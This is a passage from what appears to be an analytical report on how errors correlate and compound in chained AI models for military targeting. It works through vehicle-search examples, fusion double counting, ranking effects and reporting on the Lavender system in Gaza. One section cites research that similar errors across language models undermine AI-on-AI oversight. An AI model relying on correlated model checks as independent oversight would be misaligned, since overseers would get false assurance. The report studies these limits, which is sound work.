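Here p1 and p2 are the rates at which the two models accept false items. The first term is their product, which is the rate at which both models would accept the same false item if their errors were independent. The second term is the excess due to correlation. The same formula works for any pair of errors. In the example with the hard 2 percent, ρ is about 0.5.

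For models that process images, a correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between small image classifiers. Correlations below 0.5 were hard to reach even with separate training data and different network designs. The networks were simple by current standards, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that separate training did not bring the errors close to independence.

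*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared sensors that work on different physical principles. The study ran one detector on camera images and another on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and recorded which of 187,544 objects around a car each detector found. The camera model found 46 percent and the lidar model 60 percent. Both models missed the same 31.2 percent of the objects, whereas 21.3 percent would be expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.4.

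Distant objects are harder to detect because they fill few camera pixels and return few laser pulses. The next table compares the misses within each distance band. The last column is the product of the two miss rates.

| Distance from the car | Both detectors miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 47.9% |

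Joint misses rise steeply with distance, as the difficulty model predicts. But within every distance band they still exceed the rate expected if the sensors failed independently, so distance explains only part of the overlap. Objects that are small or partly hidden are probably hard for both sensors at any range. The sensors do have different weaknesses, which can reduce joint misses in Littlewood and Miller's model. The camera alone found 16.8 percent of traffic cones but only 2.9 percent of trucks. However, these differences are too small to offset the difficulties the sensors share.

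Running the same model twice is a much weaker check than adding a different one. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested vision-language models on clicking items in an image. A second call to the same model repeated 64 to 83 percent of its errors, and a different model gave a better warning of them. However, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows examples in which three separately trained models gave the same confident wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image.

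The largest studies of error agreement concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

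Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. One established measure, error consistency, does so as follows:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

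Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate would agree 82 percent of the time. If they agree 91 percent of the time, their error consistency is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. By that measure, models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

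That finding complicates the usual plan of improving a pipeline by improving its models. Better models make fewer errors, which nearly always helps. But if the remaining errors increasingly coincide, an improved second model removes fewer of the first model's mistakes than expected from its own error rate.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what correlation does to a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

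effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models of the same kind could never raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

Kohli also checked whether the models were simply failing on items that people find hard. Each item had 100 human answers, so Kohli used disagreement among them to measure difficulty. This disagreement explained only about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 14 percent with a finer scale. The result is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee, whose θ measures difficulty for whatever population produces the versions. An image can therefore be easy for an analyst and still be hard for every model in the pipeline, so developers can't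 find the shared blind spots by asking people which images look difficult.

A single average correlation can also hide the worst cases, in which every model fails at once. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one coefficient could capture how joint failure varies from input to input. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) supports that doubt with results from 67 models. On open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, estimates from pairwise correlations understated how often every model failed at once by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

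Choosing models from different families seems to reduce joint errors only slightly. When Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge true and false claims, cross-family pairs had a lower error correlation, 0.26 instead of 0.36. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when the models' judgments were read in another way. About half of the joint errors came from the models' individual error rates, which a change of family does not reduce.

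These language-model figures don't transfer directly to a detector trained to find vehicles. The image classifiers and car sensors are closer comparisons, and their correlations of 0.4 to 0.74 are, if anything, higher. Nobody has published a comparable correlation for Maven.

### The vehicle search with correlated false alarms

This example keeps the earlier 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, and the same stand-alone error rates for both models. The detector still flags 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles. The classifier would still wrongly accept 5 percent of the 9,900 ordinary vehicles, also 495, if it examined them all. If the two models' errors were independent, about 25 vehicles would be in both groups of 495. Suppose instead that the classifier wrongly accepts half of the detector's false alarms.

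About 248 ordinary vehicles then reach the final list along with the 81 launchers, and precision falls from 77 percent to about 25 percent. Testing the classifier alone would show no change, because it still accepts 495 of the 9,900 ordinary vehicles, but more of those 495 are vehicles that the detector has already flagged.

Gorbett and colleagues' formula gives a correlation of about 0.47 for this overlap, well within the range researchers have measured for vision models. The table applies the formula to other values.

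| Correlation between the models' false alarms | Others confirmed | Precision with 81 launchers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 119 | 41% |
| 0.47 | 248 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 354 | 19% |
| 1 | 495 | 14% |

Even a correlation of 0.2, lower than any of the vision-model measurements above, nearly halves precision. At a correlation of 1, the classifier confirms every false alarm and still loses 9 launchers, so the final list is slightly worse than the detector's list, which had a precision of 15 percent.

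An independent classifier multiplied the odds that a vehicle was a launcher by 18. A classifier that accepts half of the non-launchers it receives multiplies those odds by only 1.8. Its agreement with the first model adds very little evidence, though an officer may reasonably think it adds a lot. If only 10 of the vehicles are launchers, precision after both models is about 3 percent.

Overlapping errors have the opposite effect on the launchers themselves, because both models have to get a launcher right. If half of the detector's 10 misses are launchers that the classifier would also have mistyped, 85 pass both models instead of the 81 expected from independent errors.

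In Cao and colleagues' data, the camera and lidar models both found 37.8 percent of the objects, compared with the 27.9 percent expected if their errors were independent. Because of this correlation, a system that reported an object only when both models found it would find more objects. A system that reported an object when either model found it would find fewer, 68.8 percent instead of 78.7 percent.

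When a classifier's errors correlate with the detector's, the classifier passes on more of the launchers the detector found, but it also stops fewer of the detector's false alarms. The second effect is much larger when launchers are rare. If half of the errors of both kinds overlap, the pipeline gains 4 launchers and about 223 false targets.

### When one report arrives twice

In the cases discussed so far, each model makes its own judgment, even if the judgments are alike. Fusion can create a stronger correlation by counting a single judgment twice.

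Suppose an observer reports a launcher's position with a typical error of 100 metres. The report goes straight to headquarters. It also goes to an allied unit, whose software turns it into a track and shares the track without saying where it came from. Headquarters now has two reports that agree perfectly. If its fusion software treats them as independent, it combines them with the usual formula, in which P stands for the variance, the square of the typical error:

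1/P = 1/P1 + 1/P2

The stated error falls from 100 metres to 71, although nobody has learned anything new. If headquarters shares the combined track and it comes back again, the stated error shrinks further. After six copies it is 41 metres, and the software may classify a correct sighting 150 metres away as a second launcher.

Double counting also affects identification. If a report multiplies the odds of a launcher by 18, counting it twice raises the probability of a launcher to 77 percent instead of 15. Two independent models had the same effect in the original vehicle search, but here the second "model" only repeats the first.

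Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, guards against this without needing to know how the reports are related. It gives the two reports weights that add up to one:

1/P = w/P1 + (1 − w)/P2, with w between 0 and 1

If both reports have an error of 100 metres, the result is 100 metres whatever the weight, so a report that only repeats another adds no confidence. For positions on a map, P becomes a matrix that describes the error in each direction, and the software chooses the weight that gives the smallest combined error. Combining reports can then still reduce the error if they are accurate in different directions. If one sensor is accurate to 20 metres east–west and 200 metres north–south, and the other is the reverse, covariance intersection gives an error of about 28 metres in both directions, compared with 20 metres from the ordinary formula.

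When the reports really are independent, covariance intersection discards some information. It treats two equally good reports of a single quantity as worth no more than one, so the error stays at 28 metres instead of falling to 20. A designer who knows that two sensors have independent errors would do better to use the ordinary formula for them and save covariance intersection for tracks of unknown origin. The same idea works for identity if the software raises each report's multiplier to a power and the powers add up to one. For example, two copies of a factor of 18, each raised to the power of one half, multiply to 18 again.

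Covariance intersection guarantees that the stated error of the result is not too small only if the stated errors of the inputs are not too small. If a calibration fault has shifted both sensors' readings by 300 metres while each reports an error of 20 metres, the combined position will also be wrong by 300 metres, with a stated error far below that. Similarly, if an observer mistook a crane for a launcher, counting the report only once does not correct the mistake. If every report is labelled with its original source and every system along the way preserves the label, the software can detect repeated reports directly, without losing information from independent ones.

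## What changes when one model's output becomes another's input?

A test score measures a model's performance on the inputs in its test set. For a classifier, these are usually clean crops of vehicles, each of a type on the classifier's list. In a pipeline, the classifier receives whatever the detector passes on, which may be half a launcher, a shed or a patch of bare ground. Its accuracy can therefore fall below its test score even though the model hasn't changed.

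Suppose a classifier is right about 95 percent of well-centred vehicles and 70 percent of badly cropped ones. It is always wrong about objects that belong to none of its types, because it has to choose one of them. If 60 percent of its inputs are well-centred vehicles, 25 percent are badly cropped vehicles and 15 percent are other objects, its accuracy in the pipeline is:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.745

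A developer who tested it only on well-centred vehicles would report 95 percent.

A detector can pass its own test and still produce bad crops. In the earlier example, the box that was 3 metres too far east counted as correct, but it cuts off 30 percent of the true box. If the missing strip contains the launch tube, the rest looks like a truck. Wrong labels cause similar errors in later models. If the classifier labels a launcher as a bus, a tracker that predicts buses will stay on roads may lose the launcher when it drives into a field.

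A change of sensor can also make real inputs differ from test inputs. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a published detector, trained on one car's cameras, on a vehicle with five different cameras. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that summarizes precision across levels of recall, was 0.041, even though the software had the correct calibration for the new cameras. Re-rendering the images to look like those from the original cameras raised the score to 0.200.

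Most of the remaining gain came from correcting the timing. The detector had been trained on images half a second apart, but the new vehicle supplied ten a second, so the detector's memory of earlier images covered too short a period. Restoring the half-second interval helped raise the score to 0.420 without retraining. Such changes lower some models' scores far more than others'. On a vehicle with one camera, the same detector scored 0.014 before any correction, while a detector of another design scored 0.392. A military detector moved to a drone with a different lens, altitude or frame rate could face the same problem.

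### A cascade that diagnoses healthy crops

*Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) measured how wrongly selected inputs affect a two-stage system for assessing photographs of maize that Kenyan farmers take for crop insurance. The first model estimates the probability that the crop is damaged. If that probability reaches a threshold, a second model classifies the cause as drought or weeds. The test set had 2,616 photographs of damaged crops and 955 of healthy ones.

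The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second model's F1, averaged across classes, was 0.932 when it received all the damaged crops and no healthy ones. The whole cascade, with a threshold of 0.5, scored 0.767 on the same measure.

The gap comes from healthy crops that the first model wrongly passed to the second. It passed on 526 of them, more than half of all the healthy crops, along with 2,558 damaged ones. The second model can output only "drought" or "weeds", so it misdiagnosed all 526, 90 percent of them as weeds. On the damaged crops it received, it performed almost exactly as well as in its own test. Hagbe and colleagues had also trained the second network to tell healthy crops from damaged ones, but the cascade uses only its choice between drought and weeds.

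The two scores are not quite comparable, because 0.932 is an average over two classes and 0.767 is an average over three. The published counts give an F1 of about 0.60 for the healthy class, so the average for drought and weeds is about 0.85. On those two classes, the only ones the second model assigns, the score drops from 0.93 to about 0.85.

A stricter threshold keeps more healthy crops away from the second model, but it also discards more damaged ones:

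| Threshold | Healthy crops sent on | Damaged crops missed | F1 of the whole cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 849 | 3 | 0.618 |
| 0.5 | 526 | 58 | 0.767 |
| 0.6 | 293 | 178 | 0.821 |
| 0.7 | 124 | 426 | 0.811 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 avoids 233 false diagnoses but misses 120 more damaged crops. Raising it again to 0.7 avoids another 169 but misses another 248. The 0.6 threshold has the best F1 in the table, but it finds only 93 percent of the damage. The designers required 95 percent because a farmer whose damage goes unnoticed receives no payout.

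Nearly three-quarters of the crops in this test were damaged. When targets are rare, false routing can account for most of the next model's inputs. In the search among 10,000 vehicles, the detector passed on 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles. If the next model could choose only between types of launcher, it would have no right answer for 85 percent of its inputs. An "unknown" option, like the one in US targeting doctrine, would help.

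Hagbe and colleagues also added sensor noise to the photographs. Noise in the second model's copies cut that model's F1 from 0.932 to 0.744. Noise in the first model's copies left the second model's F1 at 0.932, and noise in both gave 0.745. They concluded that failures at the two stages add up without making each other worse. The design of the experiment almost guarantees this result, because the second model works from its own copy of the photograph and the researchers scored it on every damaged crop, regardless of the first model's output. A classifier that receives only the detector's crop can be affected by the detector's errors. Even in this experiment, noise at the first stage raised the number of healthy crops sent to the second model from 526 to about 750, and all of them would receive a false diagnosis.

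### What the interface leaves out

A model may pass the right object to the next stage but leave out much of what it calculated about that object. For example, a classifier might give a vehicle a 55 percent chance of being a launcher and a 45 percent chance of being a fuel truck, then pass on only the label "launcher".

Suppose a radar reading now arrives that is three times as likely to come from a fuel truck as from a launcher. Fusion software that has the original probabilities lowers the chance of a launcher from 55 to 29 percent. If the software has only the label and assumes that labels are right 95 percent of the time, the same reading lowers the chance from 95 to 86 percent.

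The next stage needs a timestamp as much as it needs a probability. If a position is 40 minutes old and the vehicle can travel at 30 kilometres an hour, the vehicle could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of that position, and the next stage cannot allow for this without a timestamp. It also needs the name of the original source, or it may count one report twice, as in the fusion example.

Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) studied this loss in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*. Language software of the time often identified names, then worked out a sentence's grammar, then used both to answer questions about its meaning. Each stage usually passed on only its best guess. Finkel and colleagues instead sampled many outputs from each stage, in proportion to their probability, and ran the later stages on these samples. The final answer could then draw on interpretations that the best-guess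 pipeline would have discarded. This improved results in identifying who did what to whom and in judging whether one text implies another.

Driving software still has the same problem. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of models that predict where other road users will go, notes that these models typically treat the boxes and past tracks they receive as certain. Losing this uncertainty matters most in bad weather, in poor light or when a sensor drops out, when perception is least reliable. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, compared two pipelines in simulated traffic and found that the one that carried uncertainty forward coped better with complex situations. They also caution that such planners may be sensitive to badly calibrated probabilities,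 so passing on uncertainty helps only if the probabilities are roughly right.

### Where the evidence goes wrong

Le and Huynh audited these handovers in their pipeline for insecure software, and their terms are also useful for targeting. A construction failure occurs when a stage produces wrong evidence, such as labelling a truck as a launcher. In a transfer failure, the interface omits the uncertainty, the source or the alternatives. In a consumption failure, the receiving stage fails to use good evidence or infers more from it than it supports.

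The stage that locates the faulty line of code shows how an interface can hide an error. A language model wrote out the line it identified as faulty, but in 91 percent of cases its text did not exactly match any line in the program. The software then substituted the most similar real line, which was the correct one 84 percent of the time. In the other 16 percent, the next stage received a real line from the wrong place, with no sign of the error. A targeting system that moved an uncertain position to the nearest site in its database would produce the same kind of error, because later stages would receive a precise, possibly wrong position without the original uncertainty.

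To test how much the quality of evidence mattered, Le and Huynh had the last model explain the fault in each of 50 insecure functions four times, with different evidence each time. Two raters scored the explanations without seeing which evidence the model had received.

| Evidence given to the last model | Support from evidence (1–5) | Consistency on the type of fault (1–5) | Explanations with unsupported claims |
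|---|---|---|---|
| The function only | 2.27 | 1.40 | 90% |
| Function and predicted line | 3.42 | 1.72 | 90% |
| Function, predicted line and predicted type | 3.51 | 1.40 | 86% |
| Function, correct line and correct type | 4.43 | 3.70 | 87% |

The predicted line helped the model tie its explanation to the code. The predicted type of fault made no statistically reliable difference, which isn't surprising because the detector was very poor at naming types. In a comparison of five training settings, its best average F1 for this task was about 0.10. The last model still received the label with no warning about its quality.

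Both scores rose sharply when the last model was given correct evidence, so it can use good evidence, and much of the loss must occur in earlier stages. But even with correct evidence, 87 percent of the explanations contained unsupported claims. This is a consumption failure, which improving the earlier stages would not remove. Running a stage on correct inputs is a general method for locating faults.

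The experiment cannot separate construction failures from transfer failures because Le and Huynh never gave the last model the wrong predictions together with their confidence scores. They also excluded functions for which any stage produced no output, so the results don't cover cases where the pipeline broke down completely. The last model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make fewer unsupported claims.

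### When a better model makes the system worse

Developers often tune a stage to the outputs of the stage before it. Suppose a detector's scores are too low, so that detections it scores at 0.6 are right 90 percent of the time. The team responsible for the next stage therefore sets it to accept everything that scores at least 0.6. Later, another team installs a better calibrated detector, whose detections scored at 0.6 are right 60 percent of the time. Of every 100 detections with that score, the next stage now accepts 40 false ones instead of 10. The target list then contains more false targets, even though the new detector may do better on every test when tested alone.

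*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, warns that the parts of a machine-learning system are so hard to isolate that "changing anything changes everything". In one of its examples, a model that has adapted to a badly calibrated input goes wrong when someone corrects the input. The paper also says that a chain of such adaptations can end in a deadlock, in which improving any single part makes the whole system worse.

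Improving one model can harm the models that depend on it even after developers retrain them, as Wu, Guo and colleagues showed in *Fixes That Fail* (2021). One system they tested estimates distances from a pair of cameras, then uses those distances to detect cars and pedestrians. The harm occurs partly because a test score averages over all errors, whereas the next stage depends on some outputs much more than others. A new detector might find more vehicles overall but fewer of those under trees. If the launchers are under trees, retraining the classifier can't recover the ones that the detector now misses.

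In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) measured how often better detection leads to a worse driving decision. They ran the same detector on each camera image at low and high resolution, gave both outputs to the same braking rule or planner, and compared the resulting decisions with what the scene required. In their largest braking test, with 34,149 images, the higher resolution changed the quality of the decision in 2,893 cases and made it worse in 47 percent of them. Across all their datasets and planners, that share ranged from 34 to 62 percent.

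In that braking test, using the higher resolution for every image reduced the total loss, a measure of how far the decisions were from the right ones, by about 1 percent, with an uncertainty range from an 18 percent increase to a 17 percent reduction. If the system had known which images would benefit, using the higher resolution on at most a fifth of them would have removed 31 percent of the loss.

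The braking rule was fixed and nobody had tuned it to the low-resolution output, so this harm did not come from adaptation to an old detector. In the largest test, about 60 percent of the harm came from braking too little. In the smaller braking tests, most of it came from unnecessary braking, often set off by new false alarms. In one of these smaller tests, which used accurate object positions, the higher resolution added a false object that affected the braking in 76 percent of the harmful cases and 29 percent of the helpful ones. It found an important, previously missed object in 6 percent of the harmful cases and 62 percent of the helpful ones.

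Sometimes the better detection was correct, but the next step mishandled it. In one image, the higher resolution found a bus that the lower one had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the position-estimation software put it inside, and the car braked hard. At the lower resolution, missing the bus had hidden this position error. Similarly, if a detector in a targeting pipeline starts to find vehicles at longer range, where the fusion software estimates their positions poorly, real vehicles could enter the strike list with the wrong coordinates.

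An upgrade to a detector can also help one downstream system and harm another. The change of resolution affected both the braking rule and a separate planner in 79 images, and in 40 of those it helped one and harmed the other. A platform such as Maven supplies the same detections to several kinds of work, so there may be no single version of a detector that is best for all of them.

Replacing a detector with one that found nearly the same share of objects also made about half of the affected decisions worse, so part of the harm comes from changing the detector at all. Clear upgrades still made 41 to 44 percent of affected decisions worse. An upgrade can make many decisions worse and still have a large overall benefit. On another dataset, the higher resolution made 34 percent of the affected braking decisions worse but removed 52 percent of the total loss. Pham Cong and Luong also scored each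 decision separately. When they simulated the next eight seconds in 70 cases, the single-decision scores correctly predicted whether the outcome would be better or worse 57 percent of the time, which could be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues measured longer-term effects in a driving planner whose output helps determine its own next input. Further training raised the planner's test score from 0.698 to 0.809, but in simulated driving its success rate fell from 82.2 to 78.1 percent and its collision rate rose from 4.4 to 12.2 percent.

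The retrained planner tended to begin its plans about 0.7 metres per second too fast, compared with 0.2 before. The test scored each planned path as a whole, and making the start of a path 1 metre per second faster changed the score by less than 0.001. On the road, however, the car follows only the first half-second of each plan before making a new one, so it repeats the error every time. Training the planner on the results of its own movements raised its success rate to 95.2 percent, although its test score was lower, at 0.785.

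The simulation had only 90 events, and the researchers chose half of them because the original planner had failed in them under test. The drop in success amounts to about four events, but collisions nearly tripled, which is harder to dismiss. On a public dataset, the same kind of training raised both the test score and the success rate, so a higher test score doesn't always come with a lower success rate. A targeting pipeline has a similar loop if its detections decide where the next drone flies. False detections in one valley would then draw the drones there, and they would miss launchers in the next valley.

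### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Driving offers the best civilian measurements of chained perception models, but its errors usually have shorter lives. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* expresses this in a formula for a module's error rate at time t:

error rate = own rate + sum of α × e^(−β(t − s)) over all earlier errors of the previous stage

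Here s is the time of an earlier error, α is how strongly it affects the next stage, and β is how quickly the effect fades. The study assumes the effect fades fairly fast because a car constantly receives new images that correct or replace the old ones. It tested the formula in a driving simulator by making the detectors miss objects at rates typical of snow, rain and fog, then predicting errors in object positions. When bad weather came and went, the formula predicted these errors clearly better than models that ignored propagation. In constant weather, the simpler models did about as well.

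One upstream error causes α/β further errors on average, where α is the initial strength of its effect and β is the rate at which the effect fades. If the effect fades ten times more slowly, the error causes ten times as many. A wrong detection in a car may matter for a second, but a wrong entry in a target database can mislead every later stage until somebody corrects it, so its β is close to zero. Results from driving therefore probably understate the damage from errors that a targeting system stores.

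Military targeting has other disadvantages compared with automated driving. Cars and pedestrians are common on roads, whereas launchers are rare, so a larger share of what a targeting detector passes on will be false. Other drivers seldom try to fool a car's sensors, but an enemy with decoys will look for inputs that the later stages handle badly. Driving engineers can check recorded scenes against laser measurements and human driving, while a military unit may never learn what a distant vehicle was.

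Errors may be easier to catch in targeting than in a self-driving car. The car must act within a fraction of a second, while a target record often spends minutes or days between stages, which leaves time to make another sensor pass or question a label that looks odd. That advantage shrinks for mobile launchers as forces shorten the time from detection to strike.

Errors also have different consequences in driving and targeting. A false alarm in a car often causes only unnecessary braking, while one that passes through a targeting pipeline can lead to an attack on the wrong people. A change of detector that appears neutral on a driving metric could therefore be unacceptable in a strike system.

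## How does ranking change which errors reach the strike list?

A prioritization model usually receives more records than a force can strike. Those records include false targets that earlier stages let through, and the ranking determines how many of them reach the top. Ranking also favors records whose scores are overestimated, so the highest scores tend to be too high.

### The optimizer's curse

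Suppose three targets each have a military value of zero, and a model estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 and average zero, so the model is unbiased, but the highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) use this example in *The optimizer's curse* to show why the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated.

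The effect grows with the number of candidates. The best of 10 such estimates is about 1.5 too high on average, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 too high. A detector that supplies more candidates therefore makes the top score less reliable, even if each score is as accurate as before. The effect shrinks when the true values are far apart, because the candidate with the highest true value then usually gets the highest score. This pattern remained after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures.

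Their remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which move each score towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the adjustment is:

expected true value = average + V / (V + E) × (score − average)

Suppose a model rates the military importance of candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average score is 50. If the true values and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 10, a candidate that scores 80 has an expected true value of 65, so half of its lead over the average is expected to be error.

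Adjusting the scores for expected error doesn't change their order if all the errors are of similar size. But suppose a second record scores 74 on better evidence, with a typical error of only 5. Its expected true value is 69, so it should rank above the record that scored 80, whose expected true value is lower. Ranking by raw score moves poorly supported records towards both ends of the list, and the strike list is drawn from the top. A prioritization model can correct for this only if the earlier stages pass on the uncertainty in their outputs, which many interfaces leave out.

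### The top 40 of 106 candidates

In the search among 10,000 vehicles, the detector and classifier left 81 launchers and about 25 other vehicles. Suppose the force can strike only 40 of these 106 candidates. The number of false targets it strikes depends on how the scores relate to the truth:

| Ranking | Launchers in the top 40 | False targets in the top 40 | Precision of the top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
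| Launchers always score highest | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Score is unrelated to truth | about 31 | about 9 | 77% |
| False targets always score highest | 15 | 25 | 38% |

In all three cases, the precision of the full candidate list is 77 percent, and the pipeline's accuracy over the 10,000 vehicles is 99.6 percent. Neither figure depends on the order of the list, so a commander cannot work out from either one how many of the 40 strikes will be mistakes. That requires precision at k, the share of real targets among the k highest-ranked records. Here k is 40, the number of strikes the force can make.

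If the score is the classifier's confidence, launchers will usually rank above false alarms, and more than 77 percent of the top 40 will be real launchers. Ranking by military importance doesn't push false alarms down the list in this way, because a truck mislabelled as a launcher gets a launcher's importance. Decoys can distort either ranking, because a good decoy in the open may score higher than a real launcher under a net.

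Calibration helps only if it holds at the top of the list. A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident in its few highest scores, and a test on all candidates would barely detect the problem.

Testers also need to check the top of many lists. If 36 of the top 40 entries on a single list are real, the long-run precision could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 96 percent. The result applies only to lists of about that length, since precision can be excellent in the top 40 but poor in the top 100.

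### When commanders ask for more targets

Operators get a longer list from the same models by lowering a cut-off. The next table shows the three detector thresholds from the earlier vehicle search and the precision of the extra records each lower threshold adds.

| Detector threshold | Records on the final list | Precision of the whole list | Precision of the added records |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 93% | – |
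| Middle | 106 | 77% | 43% |
| Low | 187 | 47% | 9% |

At the low threshold, precision is 47 percent for the whole list but lower among the latest additions. The area contains only 100 launchers, so a commander who insists on 150 targets will get at least 50 false ones, however good the model is.

The same thing happens over time if a force works down a fixed list. Suppose the ranking is perfect and the force strikes 40 of the 106 candidates each day. On the first two days, every strike hits a launcher. On the third day, 26 records remain, of which 25 are false. The perfect ranking postponed the false targets, but the force avoids them only if somebody stops the strikes when the list runs out of real launchers. That decision is harder in a campaign like the 2026 war with Iran, in which US forces struck an average of more than 300 targets a day.

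### Lavender's moving cut-off

Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza, is the best-known reported case of a cut-off that moved with demand. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers involved in using AI to generate targets. They said that the system rated almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for them in the rest of the population.

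A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough highly rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed constantly with the definition of an operative. When the definition was broad, he said, the output included police officers and civil defence workers. Another source once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

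*Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a strongly critical analysis, attributes the pressure for more targets to Israel's leaders. It cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By the 35th day, the army said it had attacked 15,000. That total shows how strong the demand for targets was, but it includes buildings and other targets that didn't come from Lavender, and it doesn't show that precision fell.

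Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. B. reported spending about 20 seconds on each person and checking only that the target was male, often by listening to a voice. This check could reveal that a marked man had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the latter kind.

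After the rating, officers entered marked people into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a person arrived home. The order of attack therefore depended partly on who was easiest to find. A fighter in a tunnel who had stopped using his phone would be harder to find at home than a civilian marked by mistake, so the people struck could include a larger share of errors than the list they came from. In a hypothetical list of 900 militants and 100 civilians, if the software found 20 percent of the militants and 80 percent of the civilians at home in one week, the alerts would cover 180 militants and 80 civilians, and precision would fall from 90 to 69 percent.

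### The military's denial and later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. According to the statement, IDF directives require analysts to verify each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

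Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a recorded lecture from 2023. In it, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", but also stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture predates the war, so it cannot show how officers used the ratings in Gaza. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compared the press and military accounts and noted that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

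How officers used Lavender matters more than what it is called. A spreadsheet that sorts people by score and has an adjustable cut-off has the same selection effects as a neural network, although Israel has likened Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Analysts could have removed many of the errors if they examined every person independently, but nearly all the errors concerning men would have remained if they checked only for a male voice. The two sides disagree about how thoroughly analysts checked, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

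Later work has added technical detail but less independent confirmation than its volume suggests. In *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), an interview with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, Rehak describes the method as positive-unlabeled learning. Developers have a few confirmed members and a large population whose status is unconfirmed, and the model scores everyone by resemblance to the confirmed members. The score is not a probability of membership unless someone calibrates it, and the training data contain no confirmed civilians from whom developers could calculate a false-alarm rate. Rehak cites press investigations for the system's input data, so his account doesn't fully corroborate theirs.

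Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *'NAZA'*, Abraham and Szor (2026) introduce a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and report that in many cases the intended target was not in the house when the bomb fell. The film adds witnesses, but it shares a journalist with the 2024 investigation, and some of its testimony had appeared in earlier articles.

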